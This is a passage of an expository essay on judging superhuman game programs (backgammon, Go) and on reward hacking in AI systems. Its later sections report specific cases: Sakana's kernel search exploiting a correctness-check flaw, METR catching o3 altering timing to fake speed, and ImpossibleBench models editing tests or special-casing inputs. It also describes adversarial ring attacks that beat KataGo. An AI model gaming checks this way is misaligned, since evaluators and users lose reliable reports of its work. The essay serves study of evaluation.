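Errors that cancel when a program compares two plays don't cancel in a doubling decision. A player who declines a double loses one point. If nobody can double again, a player who accepts expects 2E points, where E is the equity at the original stake, so accepting is right when 2E > −1, or E > −.5. A program that overestimates E by e tests whether 2(E + e) > −1. The error is doubled along with the stake, and it doesn't cancel because the program is comparing its estimate with a fixed number. TD-Gammon's usual error of a tenth of a point or more was easily enough to make it decide a close double wrongly.

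Scott reported, and Woolsey confirmed, that TD-Gammon accepted too many doubles in some types of position because it underestimated its risk of losing a gammon. In an invented example, a player will win 30% of the time and lose a gammon 25% of the time. The equity is .30 − .70 − .25 = −.65, so accepting the double loses 1.30 points on average. Declining loses 1 point, so the player should decline. If the network puts the gammon risk at 8%, it calculates an equity of −.48. Accepting then appears to lose .96 points, so the program accepts and loses .30 points more on average than it would by declining.

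TD-Gammon's training also left out the value of owning the cube. The program's cube decisions all depended on a 1970s formula that Tesauro had added and on equity estimates that were often wrong.

The weakness was most damaging in 1998, when TD-Gammon played 100 games over three days against Malcolm Davis, one of the experts it had faced in 1991, and lost by eight points. Davis and Tesauro both analysed the games and reached similar conclusions. TD-Gammon may have played at a superhuman level, apart from a redouble to 8 in the sixteenth game that lost it .9 points of equity. According to rollouts, it lost .050 points per game through checker-play errors, compared with .183 for Davis.

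TD-Gammon then lost that game with a gammon worth 32 points, so the cube must have reached 16. If it had kept the cube at 4, Davis could not have doubled, and it would have lost only eight points from the same gammon. With the other results unchanged, TD-Gammon would have won the match by 16 points.

The redouble was a serious mistake, but the 32-point loss also required bad luck. The final score is weak evidence of who was stronger, because luck over 100 games has a standard deviation of about 14 points even without a cube, and more with one. TD-Gammon doubled well on average. In rollouts of its 1993 session against Robertie, its doubling errors lost an estimated .013 points per game and his lost .081. Anyone who judged it by that average would have had no warning of a mistake as large as the one in 1998.

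### How often later analysis changed the verdict

*Wiggins's Boards, Blots, and Double Shots* describes an eXtreme Gammon recheck that comes closest to a proper count of such errors. Timothy Chow, who carried it out, lists ten notable disagreements with the Jellyfish rollouts in Norm Wiggins's book, three of them dramatic. The positions are numbered up to at least 128, so eXtreme Gammon overturned or seriously revised at most about 8% of the verdicts. In one of the ten it only broke a tie, and in seven the difference was less than .05 points.

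The experts were most clearly right about position 89. Jellyfish chose 22/16, 8/3, while Wiggins suspected that "most good players would choose" 8/3, 7/1. eXtreme Gammon ranked the expected human play first and Jellyfish's sixth, .078 points behind. Jellyfish's play wins more games, 35.6% against 32.3%, but it loses a gammon in 22.8% of games instead of 5.7%. Jellyfish may have underestimated that risk, as TD-Gammon did when it accepted too many doubles.

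Position 14, another of the dramatic cases, does not show that the experts were right, because eXtreme Gammon's first choice was a play that Wiggins hadn't mentioned. If the newer program is right, a changed verdict shows that the older one was wrong, but the better play may be one that no person or program had considered.

*When God is Wrong* (Woolsey, 2001) collects 21 positions from a few weeks of Woolsey's own matches in which he doubted Snowie's evaluation and a rollout supported him. Seventeen are about moves and four are about doubling. The rollouts reversed Snowie's evaluation in 19 positions and rated the choices about equal in the other two. In the most extreme case, Snowie rated a hit .007 points better than Woolsey's quieter play, but the rollout rated it .194 points worse.

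Woolsey kept the positions where Snowie seemed to have gone wrong, and he wrote that rollouts usually confirmed the program's verdict, so these figures don't mean that Snowie was wrong 90% of the time when he disagreed with it. He also used only 72 games for each choice, with an adjustment for luck, and estimated that the margin of error was usually under .05. The gap after the rollout was smaller than that for seven of the 15 reversed moves, so chance could have produced some of the reversals, especially since Woolsey was looking for them.

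Errors could also cluster in a single game. Woolsey (2001), in *A Whopper of a Game*, annotated one in which longer rollouts overturned Snowie's evaluation six times, mostly because of primes and timing. In one position, Snowie estimated the doubled player's equity at −.761, which would have made accepting the double a huge blunder, but the rollout gave −.425, which made accepting clearly right. The rollouts also showed that both human players had made serious mistakes, so Snowie's errors were no reason to trust humans in general.

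Later rollouts could overturn earlier ones too. Silver compared Snowie 4 with published rollouts by Snowie 3 of a doubles final from 2001. In one position, Snowie 3's rollout had ranked another play above the one the commentator defended, but Snowie 4's rollout put the commentator's play ahead by .024. In another, Woolsey wrote that he was "not inclined to believe" the winner of Snowie 3's rollout, and Snowie 4 rated his choice higher by .020. But in an earlier position from the same game, Snowie 4 moved a play from third place to first, ahead of the one the humans had made. Silver chose his examples because they were striking, so they don't show how often rollouts were wrong either.

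The best reason to side with the newer program in such disputes is that it is usually stronger. In Torsten Schoop's 2007 competition, Jellyfish was clearly weaker than Snowie, GNU Backgammon and BGBlitz. Backgammon Galore's *Backgammon Articles* lists Michael Depreli's two comparisons of the leading programs, and eXtreme Gammon was the strongest in the 2010 comparison. However, these results are for overall strength, and a stronger program can still be wrong about a particular position.

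Berliner judged that BKG 9.8 had missed the best play in eight of its 73 unforced decisions against Villa, or 11%. That figure and Chow's 8% measure different things, but both suggest that when a strong program's choice was debatable, it was right roughly nine times in ten. The true error rate could be higher, because Chow's method catches errors only where eXtreme Gammon's choice differs from Jellyfish's, and the two are similar neural networks that may share some mistakes, though not all. Woolsey told Scott that TD-Gammon was better than Jellyfish at priming battles and back games, but worse at direct attacks.

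### Positions that are still hard

Programs still have trouble with back games in which many checkers have been sent back. The same weakness distorted early rollouts of rolls containing a 1. The strongest recent evidence comes from games between PureTD and GNU Backgammon in which the programs kept redoubling each other. At least one of them must have been badly wrong each time, since a redouble can't be right for both sides of the same position.

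Such positions also take a long time to check. In one tangled position with a 2-2 to play, eXtreme Gammon spent more than three days on each of the two leading plays, and its results still left a 10% chance that the second was better. That figure accounts only for luck in the dice and is reliable only if the program played the position well for both sides.

### When to believe the program

By 2000, Woolsey routinely had Snowie analyse each match he played, looking two rolls ahead, and he went through every move. He had good reason to accept its evaluations by default. Jellyfish had played 300 games each against Mike Senkiewicz and Nack Ballard, whom Woolsey considered possibly the two best players in the world. It finished 58 points ahead of one and 58 behind the other, and Woolsey thought Snowie was at least as good as Jellyfish.

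His general advice was "When in doubt, believe Snowie." If Snowie marked one of his plays as a mistake and he couldn't immediately see that it was, he rolled it out. If he still preferred his play when Snowie rated it .020 behind, he thought he was quite likely right, but at .150 he thought he was almost certainly wrong.

The size of the gap between two plays' ratings could be misleading. In one position, Snowie marked a safe play as an error of .151 with the cube in the middle but only .075 when the player owned it, though the estimated chances of winning and losing were the same. In the first case, Snowie calculated that the opponent would double next turn, so it counted the mistake at the higher stake. At different scores in a five-point match, the same error ranged from zero to .196. Woolsey therefore looked at the percentages of wins and gammons before deciding how bad a play was.

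He adjusted the rollout to the type of position. Fast rollouts, with no look-ahead, were good enough for direct attacks, races and simple positions where one side waits on an anchor. Complicated games needed a program that looked ahead at each move. He avoided truncated rollouts for back games, because back games change slowly and the rollout would stop in a position that the program still couldn't evaluate.

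Woolsey discounted even the full rollout for back games. In one of the 21 positions, Snowie's evaluation indicated that he should decline a double, but a rollout indicated that he should accept, since he would lose an average of .859 points instead of one. Woolsey suspected that his position was even better than that, and that a stronger rollout might show the double itself was a mistake. He knew that Snowie played the back game too weakly, so the rollout undervalued his side. He also noticed that anyone playing Snowie could have doubled there and won a point when it wrongly declined, much as people later beat Go programs by steering into positions the programs misjudged.

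Woolsey also warned that rollouts tend to favour Snowie's original choice, so a rollout that confirms it is weaker evidence than it seems. In an invented example, Snowie is wrong in 10% of disputed positions, and a rollout reverses 70% of its wrong choices and, through bad luck, 5% of its right ones. About 3% of the choices that the rollout confirms are still wrong. Only 61% of the choices it reverses were wrong, because Snowie made nine times as many right choices as wrong ones. A reversal in a short rollout is therefore worth checking with a longer one.

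### What this asks of the human

The routine works only if the player forms an opinion before seeing the program's answer. Woolsey found Snowie's errors because he had already chosen a play and could give reasons for it. In the redoubling example, he reasoned that White would soon complete a prime and have more spare moves. Without that reasoning, he would have had no reason to question an answer that the program's output made look obvious.

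Knowing which types of position the programs play badly helps to catch only some of their errors. Woolsey described most of the 21 positions as ordinary, and for about a third of them he wrote that he didn't know why Snowie had gone wrong. A rule of distrusting Snowie only in back games and priming battles would have missed many of these errors. Someone also has to choose the right plays to roll out, because a rollout compares only the plays it is given.

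Woolsey's judgement also depended partly on the program's. He had often chosen his play using principles he had learned from Snowie's evaluations of similar positions, and he was surprised when Snowie's evaluation contradicted them. These contradictions turned out to be a useful check on the program. A principle drawn from hundreds of evaluations can be more reliable than any one of them, so an evaluation that breaks the program's own pattern is worth testing.

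Finding these errors takes a lot of skill. Woolsey had been among the ten best players in the world for years, and even he was usually wrong when he checked his objections with rollouts. A weaker player would have had less reason to object, and would probably have accepted Snowie's evaluation in all 21 positions without running any rollouts.

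## Go, where self-play produced both new theory and a blind spot

Luck makes arguments about backgammon hard to settle, but Go involves no luck. Two players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones never move, but a connected group comes off the board when the opponent fills its last liberty (an empty intersection next to the group).

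The best Go programs are also much further ahead of people than TD-Gammon was. In an interview that Lantz published, the interviewee estimated that FineArt wins about 90% of its casual online games against professionals while giving them a two-stone head start, worth 18 or 19 points. The limit of one minute per move probably helps the program, but its advantage is still very large.

### Move 37

AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul in March 2016. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge of the board. A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally above an opposing stone to press it down towards the edge. Players learn to play one only on the third or fourth line, because a higher stone lets the opponent take more territory underneath.

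*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes first-hand accounts from two DeepMind researchers of how people reacted to move 37. David Silver, who was in Seoul, recalled that Go players thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones might have made a mistake. Marc Lanctot was watching in London, where a colleague narrating the match paused and then tried to work out the reason for the move. People in the room were unsure how the game would go for the next hour or two. Lee took about 15 minutes to reply, according to Bailey's *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* Neither Silver nor Lanctot mentions anyone who had worked out how Lee could punish the move.

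In a statement after the match, which History of Information reproduces, DeepMind put the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000. This number only predicts what people do, and a terrible move would get a low number too, though people sometimes treat it as a measure of brilliance. One of AlphaGo's two networks had learned from expert games to suggest moves, and the other predicted the winner. AlphaGo combined the two methods that Tesauro had compared in backgammon, and for move 37 its prediction of the winner outweighed its estimate of what people would play.

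Silver credited the move with creating a pattern in the centre that won the game. That is hard to establish from one game, especially as AlphaGo won three others without it. KataGo, a stronger program that learned through self-play, provides a better check. According to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo would have made one other exchange first and then played the same move. This is better confirmation than TD-Gammon's own rollout of Sylvester's 4-4. But KataGo and AlphaGo combine neural networks and search in similar ways, so they may share some mistakes.

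DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2026), wrote in *From games to biology and beyond* that the move, a "single creative play", signalled that the company had the techniques to start on real scientific problems. The 4–1 result was much stronger evidence of the program's ability.

### Corner play without human games

AlphaGo started by studying thousands of expert games, so move 37 doesn't show what self-play can discover on its own. Its successor AlphaGo Zero started from the rules alone. Silver described how its corner play developed over 40 days of training. The program first found joseki, the standard corner sequences that people use, and later replaced some of them with its own sequences, which professionals now study.

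AlphaGo Zero's preferences are more credible because it played these human sequences for a while before it dropped them. Its games therefore included some direct experience of the sequences, whereas a program that has never played them may just not have found them.

The early 3-3 invasion is the best-known change in corner play. A player often claims a corner with a stone on the 4-4 point, which is on the fourth line from both edges. The opponent can invade on the 3-3 point, one step diagonally closer to the corner, and usually secures a small territory there. In return, the first player gets a wall of stones facing the rest of the board. Teachers used to discourage the invasion early in the game because a wall is most useful while the board is empty. The self-play programs invaded within the first few moves anyway. Professionals began copying them around 2017, and the play is now common.

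The experts had objected to the timing, since players already used the 3-3 invasion later in the game. They also expected a different continuation, in which the invader usually finished with an exchange on the second line that made the corner safer but strengthened the wall. The programs often leave this exchange out, so the wall keeps its weak points and the invader can play elsewhere sooner. The old advice may therefore have been reasonable for the old sequence. A player who copied the early invasion without the new continuation would lose some of the benefit.

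### What professionals learned

Go has much better evidence than backgammon of how a program changed expert play. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.8 million moves, taken from the first 60 moves of professional games played between 1950 and 2021. For each one, KataGo chose its own move and estimated the player's chance of winning after each move. The quality score is 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo estimates a 52% chance of winning after its own move and 49.5% after the player's, the player scores 97.5.

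The quality of human play barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and strong programs became available in 2017. After 2016, players also tended to depart from earlier games sooner, as measured by the first move that produced a sequence nobody in the database had played before.

Their regression separates these new moves from familiar ones, controlling for the player and the stage of the game. The table shows average move quality, in percentage points, relative to familiar moves played before the programs arrived.

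| Type of move | Before superhuman programs | After |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0 | +0.60 |
| New | −0.61 | +0.50 |

New moves improved by 1.11 points, almost twice as much as familiar ones, but were still about 0.09 points worse afterwards. The disadvantage of departing from tradition had nearly disappeared, which is a more modest finding than the paper's title suggests.

Memorising the program's moves can't explain all of the improvement. About 40% of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's, but the other 60% improved as well. So did moves 21 to 50, by which point almost every game has reached a position nobody has seen before. Players also responded better when an opponent departed from the program's choices, so they seem to have learned something more general than specific moves.

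Using KataGo to score players who train with similar programs is somewhat circular. If KataGo misjudges a type of position, a player who picks up the same error will appear to improve. KataGo is so much stronger than people that this is unlikely to explain the overall rise, but a high score for a particular move doesn't prove that the move is good. Shin and colleagues also leave open whether the programs caused the improvement and whether novelty contributed to it.

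Professional style may have started to change before AlphaGo. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the unsettled parts of the board depend on each other. They added a stone at a random point, recorded how KataGo's forecast of who would own each area changed, and combined these dependencies into one number called strategic tension. In professional games, tension was fairly steady from 1980 to 2007, rose from about 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled above its pre-2008 level, close to that of strong programs.

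The paper links the early rise to programs such as Crazy Stone, but only the timing supports this. The programs of 2008 still needed handicaps of several stones against professionals, who had little reason to copy them. The date of the rise is also uncertain, because the trend comes from 12 groups of about 150 games each. Still, someone who simply compared play before and after 2016 could credit AlphaGo with a change in style that had already begun.

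A program's style may not suit the person who copies it. Cerioli and colleagues found that human error rates in balanced positions rose steadily into the late middle game, while the programs' error rates seemed to stay low. Professionals now accept more complicated positions, but they handle them less well than the programs do. Even players who study the programs closely often choose different moves. Fanatical Futurist (2026) cites a 2022 study by a Korean league in which Shin Jin-seo, nicknamed "Shintelligence", matched the AI's choice on 37.5% of his moves, compared with an average of 28.5%.

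In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) used chess to test more directly whether experts can learn from a program. They looked for patterns in the internal activity of AlphaZero, which had learned chess through self-play, and kept those that another program could learn from examples and that human games did not already contain. Four grandmasters first solved some puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's answers to others, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same patterns.

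All four grandmasters did better in the final phase than in the first. With only four people, the result is suggestive, not conclusive. If studying the answers made no difference and nobody tied, all four would still improve one time in 16, and practice with the format could also have helped. The "correct" answer was whatever move AlphaZero chose, so the experiment tested whether grandmasters could learn to choose its moves, not whether those moves were right. Even so, the grandmasters applied what they had learned to positions they hadn't seen, a step at which many backgammon players went wrong when they copied the split.

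### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

David Wu released KataGo, a free Go program, in 2019, and many professionals use it for analysis. Its network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search then looks ahead, concentrating on the moves that seem best. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than any human.

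Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversaries solely to beat KataGo. Each adversary started with random weights and played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from its own side of the games. It could run KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers began with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the adversary improved.

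The first adversary, trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo, beat KataGo 99.9% of the time when KataGo did no search. It won through a technicality. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and human players then remove stones that have no hope of surviving. The computer rules KataGo used leave those stones on the board, where they stop the surrounding area from counting as territory. KataGo passed too early, with some of the adversary's stones still inside its territory, and lost on points. This was a mistake under the rules KataGo had trained with, but we can learn little from it about Go as people play it. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing early, that adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

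They then trained a second adversary against the patched version, and it found a much more serious weakness. It lures KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group around some of the adversary's stones, then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically puts its own chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and its estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. The adversary also beat the original, unpatched KataGo:

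| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

The last figure has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, but search clearly didn't solve the problem. At ten million visits, KataGo takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

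The adversary loses to human amateurs, but people can learn its strategy. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied its games and then won more than 90% of his own against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones, a handicap that would make a human professional almost certain to beat any opponent.

Other superhuman programs had the same weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but any win is remarkable for a player that loses to amateurs. People have since used the method to beat both programs, as well as FineArt and Sai. Separately trained programs can therefore give the same evaluation and all be wrong, which makes KataGo's favourable evaluation of move 37 somewhat weaker evidence that the move was good.

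### How far the defences have worked

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of its 50 games against a version using 32 visits. But after about 50% more training, the adversary used a slightly different ring and won 47% of its games against the same version at 4,096 visits.

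Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two defences of their own. For one, they trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. For the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. New ring attacks worked against every version:

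| Defended program | Visits per move | New attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows don't rank the defences fairly, because the attackers had different amounts of training. The defences did make attacks harder. One fresh attacker won 81% of its games against the nine-round defender at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. The researchers also found a weakness unrelated to rings. KataGo would give away two stones in a position where the rule against repetition stopped it from recapturing, and the attacker that exploited this won 91% of its games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits.

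The latest version of KataGo in these tests dates from May 2024. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still lists vulnerability to such attacks among the known flaws of programs trained this way. Tseng and colleagues suggested training a program against a varied population of opponents instead of a single copy of itself. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test of that idea in the fighting game Street Fighter. Most of the agents trained with two-player methods, including population-based ones, were harder to exploit than one trained in single-player mode, but a newly trained exploiter still beat each of them more than half the time.

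### Why self-play didn't find the ring attack

KataGo's training target was exact, since the rules determine who won each game. But its network learns to predict the winner only in positions that come up in training. In simplified form, training reduces the average of

(v − z)²

over those positions, where v is the network's prediction and z is the result, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Suppose ring positions make up one in ten million and the network gets them completely wrong, predicting +1 when the result is −1. Each error is then 4, but together they add only 0.0000004 to the average, so training does almost nothing to correct them. If the positions never come up, they add nothing at all.

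Self-play also makes these positions rare. A copy of KataGo that rates the ring as safe won't try to capture it, so the other copy never loses that way. Unlike backgammon, Go has no dice to push games into such positions.

The search can't easily make up for this, because it depends on the network's suggestions. Programs like KataGo decide which move to examine next with a score of roughly this form:

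estimated value + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

P is the network's initial preference for the move, N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of those visits in which the search tried that move, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1 and an unexamined move starts with a value 0.1 below the favourite's. If its P is 1%, the search will try it after about 100 visits, when 0.01 × √100 reaches 0.1. If its P is 1 in 10,000, the search will try it after about a million visits.

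Bailey raised a similar worry about move 37, that AlphaGo might never have learned the value of such moves if self-play had never tried them. Training adds random noise so that the program sometimes tries unlikely moves, but a ring attack takes a series of moves that look poor. If the attack needed five such moves, and noise produced each one at the right moment one time in 100, the full series would come up once in ten billion attempts.

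Other gaps in self-play are easier to explain to a Go player. ELF OpenGo often mishandled ladders, which beginners learn to read. In a ladder, one player chases a group diagonally across the board, and a single distant stone can decide whether the group escapes. Modern programs also all failed on one famously difficult problem. According to Jane Street, KataGo's developer responded by running self-play on that problem for a week on 28 GPUs.

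A shortage of examples can't fully explain the ring attack, though. In the nine-round experiment, 18% of the defender's training games were against an attacker that used rings. The defender soon beat that attacker more than 95% of the time at 256 visits, but then lost to rings whose size or interior differed slightly, which people find no harder to handle. It seems to have learned particular shapes rather than the general point that a ring can be captured. The vision transformer's failure shows that convolutional networks are not the cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, but their experiments can't separate it from a broader weakness of deep learning.

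### Misjudged positions and gamed scores

KataGo's mistake with rings is an error in its estimate of the position, and playing the game out against the right opponent exposes it. This is not specification gaming, because KataGo's objective was to win, and when it loses a ring, the result correctly records a loss. The objective therefore doesn't need to change, unlike that of the robot arm that flipped the Lego block.

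The same error could become a loophole if another program were rewarded according to KataGo's predicted chance of winning. That program could score more than 99% by building rings that were about to be captured. It would be gaming its score, even though KataGo had only misjudged the position.

The adversary makes moves that look terrible to Go players, yet it wins 97% of its games against KataGo, one of the strongest programs in the world. It has not found a new theory of Go, because it loses to amateurs, whereas AlphaGo beat one of the best players in the world. An evaluator who saw only the results against KataGo would find its play difficult to judge, and one who had learned from move 37 to discount expert disapproval might mistake it for a new theory. If the designers had wanted a strong Go player and used the win rate against KataGo as a proxy, the adversary would be a clear case of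 specification gaming. Wang's team wanted to find KataGo's weaknesses, so the same play achieved their objective.

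## Code that passes the tests without doing the task

Whether the play that beat KataGo was a success or a cheat depended on what its designers wanted from it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this dependence precise. They write J(π) for the total reward that a policy π, a complete rule for choosing actions, can expect to collect. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

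J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

A proxy reward is hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. The definition only requires that such a pair exists, so a proxy can be hackable for years before any system learns π′.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. If the owner rewards it only for cleaning the attic, then cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would rather have those two clean. This proxy reward is therefore hackable. If the owner rewards the attic and the bedroom but forgets the kitchen, the proxy is not hackable, because no set of rooms scores higher than another while being worth less to the owner.

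Even that proxy fails if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, nine days in ten, averages 0.9 on both measures. One that cleans only the kitchen, every day, scores 0 on the proxy but 1 on the true reward. Skalse and colleagues proved that once policies can randomise freely, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. Almost every practical score is therefore hackable in this sense. Knowing that a score could go wrong doesn't help an evaluator much, because they still need to know whether it did go wrong for the behaviour in question.

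### Backgammon's small gap

The objective in backgammon is to win points, and the programs' mistakes came mostly from poor estimates. But TD-Gammon's training score was hackable because it left out the doubling cube and the triple value of a backgammon. In the position from Zizka that Strehl described, the best play under that score is a major error when the cube is in use, so a program trained on the score would be right to choose it under that score.

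This gap doesn't explain the program's mistake with an opening 2-1. Keith's rollouts also left out the cube, and removing the backgammon term from his figures leaves the slot .0071 ahead of the split. TD-Gammon preferred the split, so if Keith's figures are right, it misjudged the quantity it had trained on rather than exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

### A boat that never finished

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a reinforcement learning agent that OpenAI trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which circled a harbour instead of finishing the race. Players earn points by hitting targets along the course, not by making progress round it, but the researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well a boat raced. The agent circled past three targets that kept reappearing, and it scored on average 20% more than human players.

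Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind explained this as a failure of reward shaping, which means giving rewards along the way to make a task easier to learn. Shaping is safe if each reward equals the change in some fixed measure of progress, because a boat that returns to where it started gains nothing overall. Targets that reappear break this rule, since the boat can circle back and collect the same rewards again. TD-Gammon learned only from the result of each game, so it could not earn rewards by going in circles.

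Anyone who watched a race, or recorded whether the boat crossed the finishing line, could have seen the problem at once. The score alone would not have revealed it, because programs had beaten people at many games by 2016 and a 20% advantage would have looked like a good result.

### Sakana's kernels

In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced a system that wrote CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics chips. Language models proposed kernels, and an evolutionary search kept the ones that passed a correctness check and ran fastest, and based new proposals on them. Sakana reported speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch, a standard machine learning library.

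Some of those speed-ups were false. According to Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user who examined the kernels found that the system was cheating the evaluation. Sakana then acknowledged that a memory flaw in the evaluation code had let the system "avoid checking for correctness" in a number of cases. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that outside analysts had failed to verify the claimed speed-ups.

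Sakana's search used language models but did not train them by reinforcement learning on the speed score. OpenAI and DeepSeek had used reinforcement learning to train some of the models, such as o1 and R1, but the search could find the flaw without changing any model's weights, just by keeping whatever scored best. Suppose one proposal in a thousand triggers the flaw. After 3,000 proposals, the chance that at least one has triggered it is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%, and the search will keep that proposal because no kernel that does the task can match its score.

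An evaluator could have become suspicious without understanding the kernels. A kernel has to read its inputs from memory and write its results back, which sets a minimum running time. If a task moves 4 gigabytes and the chip can move 2,000 gigabytes a second, the work takes at least 2 milliseconds. A kernel that appears to finish in a tenth of that time has not done the work. The running time has to be compared with this hardware limit, because the original code may be so inefficient that a 100-fold speed-up is possible. Rerunning the kernel in a separately written test would be an even better check.

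### What METR found in 2025

Sakana's system found its exploit while searching for high scores. The research nonprofit METR saw similar behaviour in finished models it tested before release. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini (2025) reports that METR detected reward hacking in roughly 1% of all attempts by o3, which OpenAI had trained to reason with large-scale reinforcement learning. In one task, making a kernel run faster, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs. In some of these, it altered the timing so that the test recorded almost no running time.

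The rate on one task was therefore much higher than the average. With only 24 runs, the true rate there could be from about 7% to 42%, but even 7% is well above 1%. An evaluator who sampled a few dozen attempts across all the tasks could easily have seen no cheating. METR counted the successful hacks as failures. A clock that the model couldn't alter would have prevented at least the hacks that depended on the timing.

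Code can also pass the tests without any exploit and still not be good enough to use. METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two open-source projects. The model could not see the tests, which the projects' own developers had written, and it passed them in 38% of its runs, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 submissions by hand and judged that none was ready to merge into the project.

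Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one got the main function wrong despite passing. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each of the four, against 1.3 hours to do a typical task from scratch. The code was useful, but less useful than the score suggested. Four submissions are too few to give a reliable rate, and the judgements came from METR's researchers rather than the maintainers who decide what to merge.

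In a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three projects, covering 95 of the 500 issues in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, mixed with the original human patches as a baseline. LeadDev reported that the maintainers would have rejected between half and two-thirds of the AI patches that passed the tests, depending on the model.

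These rejections show that the tests measure less than the maintainers want, but not that the models gamed anything, and a maintainer can be wrong to reject a patch. An evaluator who saw only that the tests passed could not have told whether the model had cheated or honestly solved part of the problem, and the two need different remedies. Better instructions might get a model to write the documentation, but evaluators can't rely on them to stop a model from altering the clock.

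### Tests that contradict the instructions

On an ordinary benchmark, somebody has to read the code to find out how it passed. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this by making it impossible to pass honestly. It takes existing programming tasks and changes the tests to contradict the written instructions. For example, if the instructions imply that a function should return 4, an altered test might require 5. A second version keeps the original test and adds one that contradicts it, so no consistent function can pass both.

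Zhong and colleagues told the models to follow the instructions, not to modify the tests, and to stop and report any test that was wrong. A model that passes has therefore disobeyed these instructions. For the harder tasks, which involve repairing large existing programs, they threw out any altered test that the original human fix or an empty patch could still pass. This left 349 tasks in each version. The rates below are for the version with a single altered value.

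| Model | Passed by cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48% |
| o3 | 39% |

The models used four general methods. They edited the tests, redefined when two values counted as equal, recorded earlier calls to give different answers to the same input, or wrote special cases for the test inputs. Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider mix.

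The rates depended heavily on the setting. On shorter, self-contained programming problems with a single altered value, GPT-5 cheated only 2.9% of the time. The wording of the prompt mattered even more. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under the strictest one. o3 still cheated 33% of the time under the strictest prompt. On the repair tasks with contradictory tests, letting the models end the attempt and ask for a person cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but did much less for Claude Opus 4.1. These results fit poorly with the idea that each model has a fixed tendency to cheat. Some of the cheating probably came from models that took passing the tests to be what the user wanted.

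Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost nothing, but the models also did worse on the ordinary tasks. Giving the models read-only access to the tests restored their performance on those tasks and stopped the most common method of cheating, but not the others.

A model that often cheats on impossible tasks may still earn most of its passes on ordinary ones honestly. Suppose a model solves 75% of a benchmark honestly and cheats successfully on half of the rest. It passes 87.5% of the tasks, and one pass in seven is an exploit. If it can solve only 10% of a harder benchmark and still cheats on half of the rest, it passes 55%, and 45 of those 55 points come from cheating. These figures are invented, and a model may not cheat equally often on hard and easy tasks. Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on the impossible versions of easy tasks. But the example shows why an evaluator should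 look most closely at success on tasks that nobody expected the model to solve, which are also the tasks where a real discovery would appear.

### Results from 2026

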